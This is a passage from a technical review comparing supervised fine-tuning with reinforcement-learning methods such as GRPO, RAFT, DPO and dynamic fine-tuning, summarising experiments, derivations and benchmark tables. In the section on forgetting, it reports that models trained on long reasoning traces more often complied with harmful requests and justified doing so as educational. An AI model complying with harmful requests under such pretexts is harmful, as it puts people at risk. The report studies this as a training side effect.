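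On the harder problems in the MATH dataset, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters started at 31.5% accuracy. SFT on the expert solutions lowered this to 24.3%, while GRPO raised it to 45.7% and SFT on the rewritten solutions raised it to 49.5%. Both SFT runs used the same loss, so the text accounts for the 25-point difference between them. Reinforcement learning still helped after SFT on the rewritten solutions, with GRPO raising accuracy further to 54.5%.

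The lead over GRPO is less certain than the lead over ordinary SFT. Karan and colleagues tuned the settings of their SFT runs but used default settings for GRPO. The rewritten solutions are further ahead on the average of four mathematics tests, at 53.4% to 45.7%, but most of that lead comes from one test, MATH500. GRPO scored only 31.3% on MATH500, even though it includes easier problems of the same kind as those on which GRPO scored 45.7%, so something other than mathematical ability probably lowered the score.

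They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on chemistry and medical questions. Because a language model graded the medical answers, that experiment had no exact automatic check. The self-distillation in the table is a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is the same model given the expert's solution. The columns for earlier skills show average scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics.

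| Training | Chemistry (%) | Earlier skills (%) | Medicine (%) | Earlier skills (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 60 | 35 | 60 |
| SFT on expert answers | 62 | 52 | 45 | 35 |
| SFT on a single rewrite | 61 | 56 | 46 | 51 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 62 | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| SFT on sampled rewrites | 66 | 59 | 46 | 52 |

In chemistry, more rounds of rewriting brought the text steadily closer to the model, and accuracy after training tended to rise too. The text also had to suit the particular model. Qwen did badly when trained on solutions rewritten for Olmo, a model of similar size. When Olmo trained on them, it learned to solve some problems it had failed in every earlier attempt, including one that it then solved 67% of the time.

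The rewritten answers stayed fixed throughout training, which is hard to square with the damage that slightly old answers did in the experiment on shortening. One difference is that the chemistry and mathematics runs made only one or two passes over the data, so the model may not have moved far enough for the text to become unfamiliar. (The medical runs could make up to six.)

### Dynamic fine-tuning

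Another approach leaves the text alone and changes how much each token counts. Wu and colleagues, in *On the Generalization of SFT*, begin by rewriting SFT as a policy gradient. For an example answer y*,

∇log π(y* | x) = E[(1[y = y*] / π(y | x)) ∇log π(y | x)], with y sampled from π

where 1[y = y*] is 1 if the model happens to write the example exactly and 0 otherwise. Only the term for y* survives in the average. The model writes y* with probability π(y* | x), which cancels the same factor in the denominator and leaves the SFT gradient. SFT therefore behaves like reinforcement learning with a strange reward. Only an exact copy of the example earns anything, and it earns more the less likely the model was to write it. In the toy model, SFT on AB amounts to a reward of 1/0.18, or 5.6, for AB and nothing for BA.

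Wu and colleagues blame this inverse probability for unstable training and poor generalization. Their argument needs some care, because a reward of a million for an answer the model writes once in a million attempts averages 1 per attempt. The push on the logit of an example token with probability p is 1 − p, which never exceeds 1. The factor does change how strongly unlikely text counts compared with likely text.

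Multiplying the loss by π(y* | x), and treating that number as a constant when computing the gradient, removes the factor. The example then earns a reward of 1 however unlikely it was. This is the same change of scale that turns rejection sampling into REINFORCE. But the probability of a long answer is vanishingly small. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of less than one in a billion. Wu and colleagues therefore apply the correction to each token separately, which gives the loss for dynamic fine-tuning:

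L = −Σ_t [π(y*_t | x, y*_<t)] log π(y*_t | x, y*_<t)

with the bracketed probability held constant. In code, the change takes one line. It is no longer the correction that the derivation called for, as the toy model shows for training on AB.

| Weight | Logit of A as first token | Logit of B after A |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT) | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.072 | 0.126 |
| Probability of each token | 0.24 | 0.21 |

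Weighting by the whole answer shrinks both pushes by the same factor, so it affects only the balance between examples. Weighting by token also changes the balance within an example, favouring tokens to which the model already assigns high probability.

Wu and colleagues trained several models on 100,000 mathematics problems with solutions and averaged their accuracy over five tests. A Qwen2.5-Math model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with SFT and to 31.6% with dynamic fine-tuning. The 7-billion-parameter version rose from 21.3% to 23.6% with SFT and to 37.2% with dynamic fine-tuning. Weighting by the probability of the whole answer instead of each token left the smaller model at 15.8%, no better than before training, presumably because the weights were too small and uneven for it to learn much. Using the geometric mean of the token probabilities avoided the tiny weights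 but still weighted every token in an answer equally, and the model reached only 17.2%, slightly below plain SFT. The gain therefore came from weighting tokens within one answer differently, which is a finer distinction than SFT makes and the opposite of what the granularity hypothesis recommends.

In another experiment, the smaller model generated four answers to each question before training and was then trained on the correct ones. Dynamic fine-tuning reached 35.4%, compared with 24.0% for the ordinary SFT loss on the same answers, 32.0% for GRPO and 28.7% for PPO. The experiment covered only one small model, and GRPO had only four answers per question to compare, so the result doesn't show that reweighting generally beats reinforcement learning.

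*On the Generalization of SFT* also reports a clear failure. On factual questions that people had typed into a search engine, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while dynamic fine-tuning lowered it to 30.1%. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, give a formula that makes the reason plain. For a family of losses that includes both methods, the push on an example token's logit is

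p^α × (1 − p)

The second factor is the model's error, and the first sets how strongly training corrects it. Setting α to 0 gives SFT, and 1 gives dynamic fine-tuning. If a model gives "1932" a probability of 0.01, SFT pushes toward it with a strength of 0.99 and dynamic fine-tuning with 0.0099, so dynamic fine-tuning barely teaches the model a date it hasn't already learned. At a probability of 0.9, the two pushes are nearly equal.

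A low probability can mean that the example is noisy or that the model has something to learn from it, and a fixed α treats both cases the same way. Wang and colleagues therefore make α depend on how concentrated the model's predictions are. Their loss behaves like SFT when the predictions are spread out and more like dynamic fine-tuning when they are concentrated.

Dynamic fine-tuning almost skips facts that the model doesn't know. This could be an advantage if, as Goldberg worried, SFT on such facts teaches a model to guess. But the test measured only how many answers were right, not how often the model made something up.

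Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, raise a different objection, to the training data. Studies of this kind often use mathematics solutions that are short, uneven in quality and missing steps. SFT on 20,000 solutions from a closely related collection lowered a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy on MATH500 from 77.8% to 74.8%. Training instead on short solutions to the same questions by a larger Qwen3 model raised accuracy to 82.4%. Part of dynamic fine-tuning's lead may therefore come from ignoring bad examples. If so, better examples would produce some of the same gain with the ordinary loss.

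### Does SFT only memorize?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues whose title became the slogan of a wider dispute, compared SFT and reinforcement learning on text and image tasks. It concluded that reinforcement learning carries over to unfamiliar versions of a task, while SFT tends to memorize its examples. Replies in 2026 discussed where SFT's training text comes from, how much of it there is, how difficult it is and how long training lasts, all of which can be changed without changing the SFT loss.

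Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. GRPO raised the average score on those twelve from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per question matched GRPO in mathematics but did worse on the other tasks. The gap was smaller when the solutions came from the GRPO-trained model than when they came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model less similar to the one being trained. A 70/30 mixture of the two worked best.

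GRPO also used more text than SFT, with eight answers per question instead of one. When Hou and colleagues gave SFT as many correct answers as GRPO had produced, about 39,000, it came close to GRPO on the other tasks. When they added about 98,000 wrong answers to equal GRPO's total, SFT performed as well as GRPO, and with the right mixture of sources it performed better. SFT trained the model to imitate the wrong answers as if they were right, so the improvement did not come from penalizing them. Hou and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers contain useful steps before the mistake. They also found that larger datasets included more of the rare solution methods, which the trained model then used on other tasks.

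They support this with a proof about a one-layer transformer, where each question has K correct methods. SFT generalizes to methods that make up at least 1/log K of the examples, but gets at most half of the new problems right when they require methods that make up less than 1/K. Reinforcement learning learns all the methods equally. However, the proof assumes that it uses the exact expected reward, while a real run has rewards only for the methods that the model happens to try.

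Answer format may explain some of the original gap. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the GRPO model scored 45.7% and the model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1%. Guessing would give about 10%, so that model must often have answered in a form the grading software didn't recognize.

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, look instead at the difficulty of the training examples. GRPO gets no training signal from a question when all eight answers in a group get the same reward, so it skips the hardest examples, while SFT trains on them all. They tested whether this matters in models that handle images, sorting the training examples by how many of eight attempts succeeded. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on photographs it had always mislabelled gained 7 points on similar photographs but lost 14 on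 drawings and other artistic versions of the same objects.

Removing the hard examples, which made up only 13.5% of the data, was enough to put SFT ahead of GRPO. On four tests with unfamiliar images or descriptions, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 57.6% after SFT on all the data, 59.5% after GRPO and 61.1% after SFT without the hard examples. (The paper gives the last average as 62.1%, but its four scores average 61.1%.) The result was less clear when training could change all of a model's weights instead of a small added set. In that setting, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 50.6% on the artistic images after GRPO and 45.0% after SFT on examples of medium difficulty.

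In half of these tests, the answers were single-word image labels, so loss granularity could make almost no difference. GRPO still beat ordinary SFT on the artistic images, by 3.4 points for the smaller model and 1.8 for the larger. SFT on carefully selected examples, however, beat GRPO on those images.

Stopping training early can also make supervised fine-tuning look worse than it is. Ren and colleagues point out that Chu and colleagues used synthetic tasks without long written reasoning, and that later comparisons stopped early. They trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on about 20,000 mathematics solutions with long reasoning by a larger Qwen3 model. After one pass through the data, mathematics had improved, but some other abilities had barely changed or got worse. Over eight passes, most of these other abilities dipped and then rose above their starting levels. Accuracy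 rose from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming problems.

Repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. With the same batch size and number of steps, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on the science questions, while one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%. Even training on reasoning about a toy arithmetic game raised the science score to 53.0%, so the model was evidently learning methods such as checking and backtracking, and not only mathematical facts. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse on the same data.

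In one comparison, SFT and GRPO used the same questions, batch size and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and the results on general abilities were mixed. However, the two runs used different amounts of computation, and SFT had the advantage of training on a stronger model's solutions.

That qualification applies to much of the case for SFT. The best text in these experiments came from models already trained with reinforcement learning, or from a filter that checked final answers. Models trained on such text with the token-level loss could learn what it contained and apply it to new tasks, so the loss was not the reason that earlier SFT models failed to generalize, though the text still had to be produced first.

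### What training makes a model forget

Reinforcement learning also tends to disturb a model's other abilities less than SFT does. *RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld and colleagues, attributed this to training on the model's own text. According to Karan and colleagues' summary of the finding, forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. Reinforcement learning usually stays closer to the original model because it starts from answers the model already gives.

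If so, training with a token-level loss should cause less forgetting when the text is closer to what the model would write, and the chemistry and medical experiments support this. In medicine, SFT on expert answers cut the average score on earlier skills from 60% to 35%, while SFT on the sampled rewrites left it at 52% and taught the model slightly more medicine. On-policy self-distillation, which trains on text the model generates during training, did no better than SFT on the rewrites. Every method caused some forgetting.

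Other properties of a text matter besides distance. Ren and colleagues compared SFT on mathematics solutions with and without the long reasoning that led to them. The questions and final solutions were the same, but the models trained with the reasoning became much more likely to comply with harmful requests. Their responses often justified complying, for instance by stating that a request was for educational purposes. Such justifications appeared in 67% of the 14-billion-parameter model's responses after training with the reasoning, 31% after training without it, and 6% before training.

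Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, then used a token-level signal to try to repair the forgetting this caused. The signal came from on-policy distillation on ordinary chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher.

| Model | Questions about the documents (%) | Following instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| After SFT on documents alone | 43 | 45 |
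| After SFT on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41 | 83 |

Distillation restored most of the lost behaviour without erasing the new knowledge, even though it used no reward for whole answers. The chat portion of the SFT data consisted of Qwen3-8B's own answers, but including them had not been enough to preserve the behaviour.

A further test explains why. The lab sampled answers from Qwen3-32B and, without filtering them, trained the same model on them with SFT. The model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate, even though on average this training should change nothing, for the same reason that a constant reward has no effect on the expected policy gradient. According to the lab, each small batch differs from the average by chance and nudges the model slightly. The stored answers then no longer match the model, and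 more training on them moves it further away. In on-policy distillation, the student writes new answers after every step, and the fixed teacher pulls it back when it drifts.

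## Removing one part of reinforcement learning at a time

Reinforcement learning normally combines fresh answers with negative examples, and SFT has neither. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models with both, with only one, and with neither. This experiment and the others on negative examples below used rewards from an automatic check, so they are evidence about RLVR and bear on RLHF only by analogy.

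### Four recipes for judging programs

The models learned to judge programs without running them. Each prompt contains a competitive programming problem and two to five candidate programs, exactly one of which passes every test. The model writes out its reasoning and then its choice. It earns 1 for the right choice and 0 for a wrong one, and loses 1 for an answer in the wrong format. Guessing at random would succeed 32.1% of the time.

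Venkatkrishna and colleagues started from models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek's R1. Every recipe ran for 781 updates with a batch size of 64, about one pass through the 50,000 training prompts.

In GRPO, the model writes 16 new answers to each prompt, and training compares them with one another. The weight on answer i is its group-relative advantage:

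A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The weights in a group always add up to zero, and they are all zero if every answer earns the same reward.

RAFT, or reward-ranked fine-tuning, is rejection sampling fine-tuning with new answers generated at every step. In this experiment, it kept at most five correct answers per prompt. DPO used stored pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Venkatkrishna and colleagues selected these pairs from 100 answers per prompt that the starting models had generated in advance. SFT used the correct answers from the same stored set.

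The table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over four test sets.

| Recipe | Fresh answers | Negative examples | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | No | No | 18.7 | 39.9 | 58.6 |
| DPO | No | Yes | 21.1 | 55.9 | 73.9 |
| RAFT | Yes | No | 32.3 | 52.7 | 67.2 |
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | 44.4 | 65.1 | 80.5 |

DPO trailed GRPO by 23.27 points at the smallest size but only 6.65 at the largest, so fresh answers seem to matter less as models grow. RAFT trailed GRPO by about 12.6 points, with little difference between sizes. SFT trailed RAFT by 13.6 points at the smallest size and 8.6 at the largest. (Shortening the written reasoning was the costliest change at 14 billion parameters, at 26 points.)

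The benefit of adding negative examples or fresh answers to SFT also depends on whether the other is present. At 14 billion parameters, negative examples alone gained 15.3 points, fresh answers alone gained 8.6, and both together gained 21.9, slightly less than the sum of the separate gains. At 1.5 billion, the separate gains were 2.4 and 13.6, but both together gained 25.7, well above their sum of 16.0.

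### Answers that never finish

Much of the pattern at the smallest size comes from unreadable answers, which counted as wrong. The small DPO model often rambled without reaching a verdict, and only 43% of its answers contained a readable choice, compared with 73% for RAFT and 99% for GRPO. DPO could therefore score well below random guessing.

Dividing each average score by the share of readable answers gives a rough accuracy for the answers that contained a choice. At 1.5 billion parameters, this is 49% for DPO, 44% for RAFT and 45% for GRPO, so GRPO's entire lead comes from finishing its answers more often. The calculation may overstate DPO's accuracy if its model finished more often on easy lists. At 14 billion parameters, where nearly all answers were readable, the figures are 74% for DPO, 69% for RAFT and 84% for GRPO. GRPO's lead in the large model therefore reflects more accurate choices,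 but the claim that fresh answers matter most in small models rests largely on differences in how many answers were readable.

GRPO's reward also helped directly with this by penalizing answers that ran close to the length limit or were badly formatted. RAFT discarded such answers.

### What the design can say about granularity

Aletheia never varies granularity alone. All four recipes label each whole answer right or wrong by its final choice. RAFT and SFT use the same next-token loss and train only on correct answers, yet their scores differ by 8.6 to 13.6 points, so the loss cannot explain the gap. The obvious explanation is that RAFT trains on answers from the current model, while SFT trains on answers the starting models wrote before training.

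Granularity doesn't explain the gap between RAFT and GRPO either. Both sum the log-probabilities of the tokens in an answer and give each of those tokens the same advantage or label. They differ in which answers they use and how heavily they weight each one. DPO and SFT do differ in granularity, but DPO also trains on wrong answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of comparing whole answers from the effect of lowering the probability of wrong ones.

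Other settings changed along with the two ingredients. RAFT's learning rate was twice GRPO's and four times DPO's, and only GRPO and DPO had a reference model. The recipes had the same number of updates, but at 14 billion parameters a GRPO step cost about $37, a RAFT step $13, and a DPO step $7, including the cost of building the stored pairs. Venkatkrishna and colleagues ran each recipe with only one random seed.

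One of these details mattered more than the negative examples did. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 67.2% when RAFT trained it on at most five correct answers per prompt, but 51.2% when RAFT trained it on all of them. Without the limit, a prompt that the model solves 15 times out of 16 supplies 15 times as many training examples as a prompt that it solves once. The limit reduces that ratio to 5 to 1. Both versions used fresh answers, no negative examples and the same loss, yet their scores differed by 16 points, which is more than the 13 points by which RAFT trailed GRPO.

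The gaps also varied with the evaluation and the model. On lists that contained near misses (wrong programs that passed 70 to 90% of the tests), the large DPO, RAFT and GRPO models scored between 65% and 68%, while SFT scored 49%. When the candidates came with misleading claims, such as a claim that a wrong program was the official solution, GRPO scored 84%, DPO 71% and RAFT 62%. With Olmo 3 7B as the starting model, RAFT was only 5.4 points behind GRPO.

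Venkatkrishna and colleagues then had the trained models choose among 16 programs for each of 1,055 new problems. The large GRPO model's choices were correct 24.8% of the time, DPO's 23.8% and RAFT's 23.3%. Choosing at random would have given 15.6% and choosing perfectly 26.2%, so the recipes had little room to differ, and chance could explain the differences among these three.

### Why wrong answers should make no difference on average

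Negative examples helped at every size, which is surprising given the earlier result that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. It is even more surprising because, with fresh samples, training only on right answers and training only on wrong answers give the same expected update. If p is the model's chance of success on a prompt, raising the log-probability of each right answer it writes gives an expected update of ∇p. Lowering the log-probability of each wrong answer gives −∇(1 − p), which is also ∇p.

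However, any single batch departs from the average, and GRPO and RAFT are noisy on different prompts. The model has nothing to learn from a prompt it always solves, and GRPO gives every answer to such a prompt an advantage of zero. RAFT rewards every answer equally, like the constant reward in the translation experiments, so its gradient updates cancel only on average.

On such prompts, RAFT therefore amounts to training on the model's own unfiltered answers, which made Qwen3-32B worse in Thinking Machines Lab's test. This could explain why the limit of five helped so much. It also fits the training curves in Aletheia, where RAFT's reward rose steadily in the smallest model but flattened or fell in the larger ones, which produce more correct answers.

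Training on wrong answers causes the same trouble on prompts that the model never solves, because it pushes probability away from whatever the model wrote without a right answer to guide it. Xiong and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters using REINFORCE, with rewards of 1 and −1 and no baseline. Removing prompts with only wrong answers from each batch improved the reward markedly, while removing those with only right answers had little effect. The model started at 13% accuracy on the test problems, so it presumably met far more prompts with only wrong answers than with only right ones.

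Noise doesn't explain one result in their ablation. Subtracting the group's average reward also gives zero weight to prompts with only wrong answers, yet it didn't improve the reward and moved the model further from its starting point. Dividing by the standard deviation added little once the uninformative prompts had been removed.

### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight new answers per problem in each batch. One run used only the right answers and another only the wrong ones. They also tried a weighted version of REINFORCE that used both but gave right answers a tenth of the usual weight. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and the percentage solved at least once in 256 attempts.

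| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Weighted REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

A model that never trained on a correct answer nearly matched GRPO on the first attempt. A model trained only on correct answers did worse over many attempts than it had before training, because it kept repeating a few solutions. The AIME results for 256 attempts are less reliable because the competition has only 30 problems, so each one changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

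Zhu and colleagues explain the result by the probabilities the model already assigns to each continuation. Suppose that after "The bridge opened in" the model gives "1923" a probability of 0.5, "1932" 0.4 and "1924" 0.1. Penalizing "1923" lowers its logit by 0.5 and raises the other two in proportion to their probabilities, by 0.4 and 0.1. "1932" gains the most, although it was never marked as correct in training. Rewarding "1932" would instead raise its logit by 0.6 and lower the other two. That is better if "1932" is the only right answer, but it also lowers the logit of any other correct continuation.

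Penalizing wrong answers works only if the model has good alternatives. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without long reasoning. With long reasoning, it already solved 94.5% of the MATH problems. Zhu and colleagues trained it to answer without long reasoning. Penalizing wrong answers brought it to 94.0% and GRPO to 93.9%, while training on right answers did not improve it. The penalties evidently brought out an ability the model already had. Both models came from the Qwen family, which is known for strong reasoning before any such training.

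Training on wrong answers alone also caused performance to decline noticeably after hundreds of updates, which did not happen with the weighted version. A small amount of training on right answers seems to be enough to keep the model stable.

### A small loss without them

Negative examples mattered much less in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, where RAFT came close to REINFORCE. The team then added importance ratios and clipping to RAFT because they took more than one training step on each batch. This version, RAFT++, averaged 56.1% on three mathematics tests with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 56.3% for GRPO. With the Llama model, RAFT++ averaged 27.6% and GRPO 28.4%. RAFT with importance ratios but no clipping did worse than plain RAFT, so most of the benefit probably came from clipping, which stops updates that have gone too far.

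Xiong and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit, which let unlikely tokens gain more probability, to slow the loss of variety that eventually let GRPO overtake RAFT++. This kept the Llama model's answers more varied and improved the later part of training, again without any negative examples. Preserving variety therefore seems to be a large part of what negative examples do, and it can be done in other ways. In Aletheia, however, RAFT++ scored 60.4% at 14 billion parameters, worse than RAFT with the limit of five.

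### A supervised loss for wrong answers

If negative examples are what ordinary SFT lacks, it should be possible to add them without reinforcement learning. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, did this with negative-aware fine-tuning. Their method starts from the fact that a model's answers are a mixture of right and wrong ones:

π_old(y | x) = p π⁺(y | x) + (1 − p) π⁻(y | x)

where π_old is the model that wrote the answers, p its success rate on the prompt, π⁺ the distribution of its right answers and π⁻ that of its wrong ones. The policy π should learn to match π⁺. Putting π in the place of π⁺ and solving for π⁻ gives an implicit model of the mistakes:

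π⁻(y | x) = [π_old(y | x) − p π(y | x)] / (1 − p)

Training then maximizes the likelihood of right answers under the policy π and of wrong answers under the implicit model. Raising a wrong answer's probability under the implicit model lowers its probability under the policy. In the toy model, p is 0.38 and the wrong answer AA has a probability of 0.42. If the policy also gives AA 0.42, so does the implicit model. If the policy gives AA a probability of 0, the implicit model gives it 0.42 / 0.62, or 0.68.

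Negative-aware fine-tuning produces the same update as GRPO on answers the current policy has just written. If p is the fraction of answers that are right, a right answer gets a weight of 1 and a wrong one −p / (1 − p). Multiplying both weights by √((1 − p) / p) gives GRPO's advantages exactly. With 4 right answers out of 16, for example, 1 and −0.33 become 1.73 and −0.58. The methods differ only once the policy has moved away from the model that wrote the answers. GRPO then drops some updates completely, while negative-aware fine-tuning changes their weight gradually.

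The derivation concerns whole answers, but Chen and colleagues apply the loss to each token, because the probability of a whole answer depends so heavily on its length that training becomes unstable. They trained models with each method on the same mathematics questions for about 5,000 updates and averaged the scores on six tests. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 31.6% to 48.3% with rejection sampling fine-tuning, 49.5% with GRPO, 51.2% with DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, and 51.7% with negative-aware fine-tuning. A 32-billion-parameter model rose from 29.6% to 52.8% with rejection sampling fine-tuning, 59.9% with DAPO and 59.2% with negative-aware fine-tuning. At that size, rejection sampling fine-tuning, which trains only on right answers, achieved almost 80% of the gain from negative-aware fine-tuning.

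Part of the method's success came from how it weights prompts. Without the extra factor, the expected update on a prompt is ∇p / (1 − p), so a prompt that the model solves 95% of the time contributes 20 times its plain policy gradient. A factor of 1 − p removes this emphasis on easy prompts, while GRPO's factor gives ∇p / √(p(1 − p)), which favours very hard and very easy prompts equally. The two factors worked about equally well, and both worked better than no factor. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also reports benefits from uneven weighting, particularly in training from scratch. Chen and colleagues also found that very strong penalties for wrong answers made the model worse.

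The table puts the experiments side by side. "Both" means GRPO, except in the rows for Chen and colleagues, where it means negative-aware fine-tuning.

| Experiment | Before | Right answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, Qwen 7B (RAFT++) | 23.6 | 56.1 | 56.3 |
| Xiong and colleagues, Llama 3B (RAFT++) | 13.1 | 27.6 | 28.4 |
| Zhu and colleagues, Qwen 7B, MATH | 63.2 | 74.1 | 76.3 |
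| Chen and colleagues, Qwen 7B | 31.6 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen 32B | 29.6 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Venkatkrishna and colleagues, 14B | – | 67.2 | 80.5 |

Aletheia is the outlier, possibly because of its task. A model choosing among a few programs is often right by luck, so many of its "correct" answers contain bad reasoning, and RAFT trains on that reasoning as if it were good. GRPO would penalize the same reasoning whenever the guess turned out wrong. Lucky answers are much rarer in mathematics, where the model has to produce the number itself. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would also partly explain why Venkatkrishna reached different conclusions from Zhu and Xiong, whose experiments were otherwise similar.

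### Wrong answers in stored data

This changes when training reuses old answers. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) weights each answer by its reward minus an adjustable baseline. A low baseline emphasizes good answers, and a high one penalizes bad answers more. Experiments on a simple simulated choice problem and on language models learning to reason showed that successes matter more than failures when the answers are old.

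Lowering the baseline from the group average r̄ to r̄ − δ changes the update to

Σ (r_i − r̄) ∇log π(y_i | x) + δ Σ ∇log π(y_i | x)

The second sum is the SFT update on all the stored answers, good and bad. It averages to zero for answers sampled from the current policy, but older answers pull the policy back towards the model that generated them, as both *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) point out. With older answers, the full update therefore favours good answers and also keeps the policy close to that model, much like a KL penalty.

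Lowering the baseline may not limit the update enough. In the earlier toy example with old answers, a baseline of 0.38 gave a push of 0.155 on the logit of B after A, when the correct value was 0.054. Lowering the baseline to 0.28 reduces the push only to 0.119, and any baseline above zero lets the logit keep growing. Le Roux and colleagues show that guaranteeing stability generally requires a baseline as low as the worst reward, which leaves no answer with a negative weight.

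*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared the lowered baseline with GRPO on slightly outdated answers. The lowered baseline averaged 48.4% over seven mathematics tests, against 46.4% for GRPO. It scored 9 points higher on MATH500 but 1 to 5 points lower on the three AMC and AIME problem sets. More emphasis on success is therefore not always better, even with outdated answers.

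Outdated answers also upset the balance within a group. GRPO's weights add up to zero, but *ASymPO* (2026) describes how right and wrong answers can enter the loss at different scales, and so no longer offset each other, when some machines generate answers while others update the model. In Aletheia, a version of GRPO that made four updates per batch scored 5 to 10 points lower than one that made a single update. The four-update version also switched to one importance ratio for the whole answer, so outdated answers may not be the only cause.

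Stored wrong answers can still be useful. In Aletheia, DPO used them to beat SFT by 15 to 16 points in the two larger models. Unlike plain REINFORCE, DPO puts less weight on each pair as the margin grows.

Human preferences don't give a fixed division between right and wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues note that an automatic check labels each answer independently, whereas RLHF usually subtracts the batch's average from the reward model's scores. An answer that scores 3 is then a positive example in a batch with answers that score 1 and 2, but a negative one with answers that score 4 and 5. Training "on right answers alone" therefore isn't well defined, and the sizes of the gaps measured here can't be assumed to carry over to RLHF.

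## Changing only the granularity

GRPO, RAFT and DPO all learn from judgments of whole answers, so comparing them can't show what those judgments contribute. A few experiments come closer to changing only the granularity, but they don't all change the same unit, and the meaning of "token-level" varies between papers.

### One action or many

An RLHF algorithm can treat each token as an action, as PPO does, or the whole answer as a single action. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian et al.) compared these options using the same SFT model and the same reward model, trained on preference comparisons.

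With the whole answer as one action, REINFORCE gives every token in the answer the weight

R(x, y) − b

where R is the KL-penalized reward and b is a running average of past rewards. The token version, which they call vanilla policy gradient, gives token t the weight

R_t + R_(t+1) + … + R_T − b(x, y_<t)

Here the last token's reward, R_T, includes the reward model's score, and all the other rewards contain only KL penalties. Both versions therefore count the finished answer's score in full for every token. The token version leaves out the KL penalties of earlier tokens, which token t can't affect, and its baseline is a learned prediction made at each token from the text so far. Neither difference changes the expected gradient.

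In the toy model, REINFORCE with a baseline of 0.38 gives both tokens of AB a weight of 0.62. A perfect token-by-token baseline gives A 0.62 and B 0.70, because the chance of success has dropped to 0.30 by the time the model writes B.

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answers to the reference answers in the data. RLOO is a version of REINFORCE that samples several answers to a prompt. Each answer's baseline is the average reward of the others.

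| Training | Action | Summaries, Pythia (%) | Dialogue, Pythia (%) | Dialogue, Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | Whole answer | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, four samples | Whole answer | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

REINFORCE beat vanilla policy gradient by 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. Each figure comes from 1,000 test prompts, so chance could account for all three differences. PPO did much worse, but it also differs from REINFORCE in other ways, and in the Llama dialogue experiment its answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 47.2 for REINFORCE. RLOO's lead over REINFORCE is larger than REINFORCE's lead over vanilla policy gradient in every column, although RLOO and REINFORCE use the same unit of action. (RLOO also had four samples per prompt to learn from.)

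Ahmadian and colleagues also varied how much PPO relies on its value model, which predicts the final score from a partial answer. At one extreme, every token gets credit for the full outcome, as in vanilla policy gradient. At the other, a token gets credit only for its own reward and the change it makes in the predicted score. In the toy model, with exact predictions, this second setting would give the tokens of AB weights of −0.08 and +0.70. In the Llama dialogue experiment, the reward fell steadily as training moved towards the second setting. With exact predictions, the expected gradient would be the same at every setting, so the drop probably came from errors in the value model's predictions, which a score for the finished answer doesn't need.

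### Scores for single tokens

A more radical change is to score individual tokens. In the LessWrong discussion of OpenAI's summarization models, one argument was that people often object to a particular token, so they could give feedback on that token. If RLHF works because it scores whole answers, feedback on individual tokens should make it worse.

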